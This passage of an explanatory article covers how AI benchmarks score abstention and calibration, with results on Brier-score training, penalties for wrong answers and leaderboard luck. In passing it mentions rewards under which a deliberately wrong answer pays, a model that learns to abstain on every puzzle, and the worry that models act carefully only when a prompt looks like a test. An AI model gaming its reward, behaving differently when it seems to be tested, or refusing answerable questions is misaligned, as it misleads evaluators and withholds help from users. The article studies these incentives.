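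The small models mostly ignored the threshold even when told how likely they were to be right. Moon showed each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether the model would give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the small models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three percentage points.

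The frontier models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and Moon's largest model has 32 billion parameters, so newer systems may do better. For now, announcing a penalty is a good way to test whether a model adjusts, but an organiser can't assume it will.

### Training on the score

Models respond much more when developers build the scoring rule into training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rule described in the previous section, which gives one point for a right answer minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For comparison, they trained another copy with the usual reward, one point for a right answer and nothing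 else.

| Test and training reward | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Six other tests, usual reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six other tests, with Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With the usual reward, the model's calibration error and Brier score both equaled its share of wrong answers, as one would expect if it always reported 100% confidence. The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

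Much of that improvement required only lower confidence overall, though. If the new model had given every answer 62% confidence, its Brier score would have been about 0.235, not far from the 0.21 it achieved. A better test of whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones is to compare its confidence in each. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one has the higher confidence 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that can't tell them apart.

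The reward mattered more than the prompt here too. Asking the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without such reasoning.

Propriety alone isn't enough for a training reward, however. In a tournament the organiser chooses the event, but here the model chooses the answer whose correctness it then forecasts. Damani and colleagues point out that adding a log score to the point for a right answer can make a deliberately wrong answer pay. Suppose a model is 50% sure of its best answer. Giving it honestly has an expected reward of

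0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19

while giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence earns exactly zero. The wrong answer is better whenever the model is less than about 65% sure. With the Brier score, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.25 and the wrong one still earns zero. The proof that the combined reward works requires a bounded score, which the Brier score is and the log score isn't.

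On mathematics, the Brier reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. First training the model on written examples of uncertainty reduced the error further, to 0.08, but accuracy on unrelated tests fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the conventionally trained model. A developer who tested only the skill being trained could easily miss this loss.

Mohamadi and colleagues instead trained models with a fixed penalty for wrong answers and none for "I don't know". Training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles with a penalty of 1 cut its wrong answers from about 15% to under 2%. It abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, so it wasn't abstaining at random. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent reward, notes that such a rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure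 that it knows its own chance of success.

Training one model to adjust its abstention to any announced penalty has proved harder. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty on competition mathematics, the abstention rate was 34 percentage points higher at a penalty of 10 than at a penalty of 0. With a single model given the penalty in its prompt, the difference was only 8 points.

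Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. At an unfamiliar threshold of 30%, the model answered 17% of the questions, compared with 31% at 50%, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. A version trained on four thresholds answered more questions at lower thresholds. But at a threshold of 75%, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions each version answered from 5% or less to more than 90%.

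### The developer's choice of version

Human contestants who want first place have to decide to gamble, but an AI developer can end up submitting a model that gambles without intending to, simply by testing several versions and choosing whichever ranks best. The competition-mathematics models show how the scoring rule affects which version a developer would choose. Mohamadi and colleagues report each model's shares of right and wrong answers, so we can calculate its score per 100 questions under different penalties.

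| Penalty used for the ranking | Model trained with penalty 0 | Model trained with penalty 1 | Model trained with penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 87.6 | 62.9 |
| 1 | 77.2 | 81.4 | 60.1 |
| 10 | −25.4 | 25.1 | 35.4 |

A developer who wanted to top an accuracy leaderboard would submit the first model, even though the second makes about five fewer mistakes per 100 questions and gets only one fewer right.

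Kalai and colleagues found the same conflict when they tested a simple safeguard on four frontier models. The model answers each question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. Without an announced penalty, the safeguard lowered accuracy but raised right answers minus wrong ones for all four models. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, while its right answers minus wrong ones rose from 2% to 21%. A developer who selects by accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, and one who selects by the second measure would adopt it for all four, whether or not the models have motives of their own.

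When the prompt included the rule, the safeguard improved scores under every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because Kalai and colleagues changed the procedure for that case. After a disagreement, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Choosing the best-scoring of several versions can also reward gambling. Suppose a benchmark gives a point for each correct answer and deducts one for each mistake, and a system is 45% sure of each of its answers to 100 difficult questions. Answering them all loses 10 points on average, but has about a 13% chance of raising the score. If a developer tried ten versions that guessed independently, at least one would raise its score about 76% of the time, and the developer could submit that one. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower. A hidden set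 of questions and a limit on submissions would reduce it further.

### Asking with and without the option to abstain

Nobody knows what the Good Judgment Project's volunteers would have said on the questions they skipped. But a grader can ask an AI system every question twice, once allowing abstention and once requiring an answer. The forced answers then show which of the skipped questions the system would have answered correctly.

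Results from Kalai and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right and 30% wrong, and declined about 33%. When told never to abstain, it got 46% right. If its other answers stayed the same, it got 27% of the questions it had declined right (9 of the 33 percentage points), compared with 55% of those it had chosen to answer. On that assumption, Claude had declined questions it was more likely to get wrong, and declining them scored better on average than answering them under any penalty for wrong answers above about 0.4.

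Many refusals can be bad even when abstaining seems justified on average, though. With a threshold of 50% and the "I abstain" line, OLMo 3 declined 483 of Moon's 500 questions. When forced to answer those 483, it got about 155 (32%) right. That rate is below the threshold, but a better policy would have answered some of those 155 questions.

Moon tried one such policy on all 12 versions of the models. It took the forced answer to each question, asked the same model whether that answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability that the answer was correct. It kept answers with a probability above 50%. This policy answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. When the models decided for themselves with the "I abstain" line, they answered 7% and got 82% of those right. With half a point for each abstention, the policy gained 0.092 points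 per question over always abstaining. The models' own decisions gained 0.025, and a perfect choice of when to answer would have gained 0.237.

The comparison favours the policy because Moon fitted the conversion on the same set of questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the advantage disappeared, and at a threshold of 75% the policy did clearly worse than the models' own decisions.

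A system forced to answer may give a different answer from the one it would have given voluntarily, because changing the prompt can change the answer. Moon's estimates of how well the models chose when to abstain depended on how these changed answers were treated. Even so, the double test gives graders much better evidence than volunteer tournaments had, and graders don't need something like Metaculus's 40-question rule to compare systems that answer different numbers of questions.

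### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

A perfect forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance still scores poorly when it doesn't happen. On a question with a fixed answer, a system that knows the answer earns the point every time, so no rival can beat a perfect system by luck. But current systems are imperfect, and luck still affects which questions a benchmark includes.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect, known as the winner's curse, on 14 benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, which tests systems on 500 real software problems. In a snapshot of its leaderboard from February 2026, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. To estimate how much of that was luck, the researchers:

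1. drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats
2. ranked all the entries on that draw
3. measured how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full benchmark
4. averaged this excess over 5,000 draws, then scaled it down because the full benchmark has more tasks.

Correcting for the estimated inflation of 0.9 percentage points reduces the leaders' scores to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The two leaders finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws and the third-placed entry in 26.4%, so the order of the top three is close to arbitrary. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group whose members the benchmark can't reliably separate.

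Across the 14 benchmarks, the inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest figure came from a test with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

As a check, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half, chose the winner on one half and rescored it on the other. The winner's score was too high by an average of 2.38 points before their correction and off by 0.73 afterwards. That is good evidence that the inflation is real and that the correction removes most of it.

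If the 13 leading entries were equally good and succeeded or failed independently, the luckiest would typically score about three points too high. The estimate of 0.9 is much lower, partly because the entries differ in ability and partly because their errors are correlated. They tend to solve the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks raises every entry's score without changing the ranking.

Related tasks, however, give less information than the same number of independent ones. The 500 software problems come from only 12 projects, and a system that handles one project badly may fail many of its tasks. Even so, treating each project's tasks as a group hardly changed the estimated inflation here. Tests of fixed facts also rarely contain a question like the election in Paleka and colleagues' example, where one guess could decide the whole ranking.

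The 0.9 points account only for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes. Xu and colleagues leave out variation between runs, training on the test questions, and developers reporting only their best results, so the leaders' true scores could be lower still.

### The case against penalties

Critics can fairly object that any penalty is arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues stress that the harm from a mistake depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. If the penalty doesn't match the harm to users, an overconfident or underconfident system can outscore one that serves them better.

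Plain accuracy also sets a confidence threshold for answering, at 0%, so using it doesn't avoid the problem of choosing one. Hardly anyone wants an answer that is almost certainly wrong, so even a rough penalty for wrong answers is probably an improvement for questions where mistakes matter. Reporting results under several penalties lets readers use the one that best reflects how serious a mistake would be for them, although leaderboards will still need a headline number and developers will probably aim for it.

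Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model might therefore learn to be careful when a prompt looks like an exam and to guess otherwise. Moon's finding that one extra sentence can undo trained abstention makes this a serious worry. Benchmarks could instead leave the penalty unstated and set it according to the context, which would test whether a model can judge how much a mistake matters. But as Kalai and colleagues say, someone would have to put a number on each harm.

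Penalties for wrong answers can also make systems abstain too often. The mathematics model trained with a penalty of 10 gave about 26 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the model trained without one, and about 9 fewer wrong answers. That is an improvement only if a wrong answer does at least three times as much harm as a right answer does good. In the logic-puzzle experiment, the model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

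But even with the penalty, answering some questions could earn more than refusing them all. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the logic-puzzle models with a penalty of 20, the one trained with a penalty of 10 earned 0.56 points per question, while always abstaining earns zero. The training had failed to find a higher-scoring policy. Developers may be able to fix this with better training, and graders can detect it by requiring a system to answer the questions it declined and checking how many it gets right.

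Graders could avoid choosing a penalty by asking for a probability with every answer, but this would depend heavily on calibration. On tests unlike its training questions, the model that Damani and colleagues trained with the Brier score still had an average calibration error of 21 percentage points. A user who accepted only answers stated with 80% confidence might find that about 60% of them were right.
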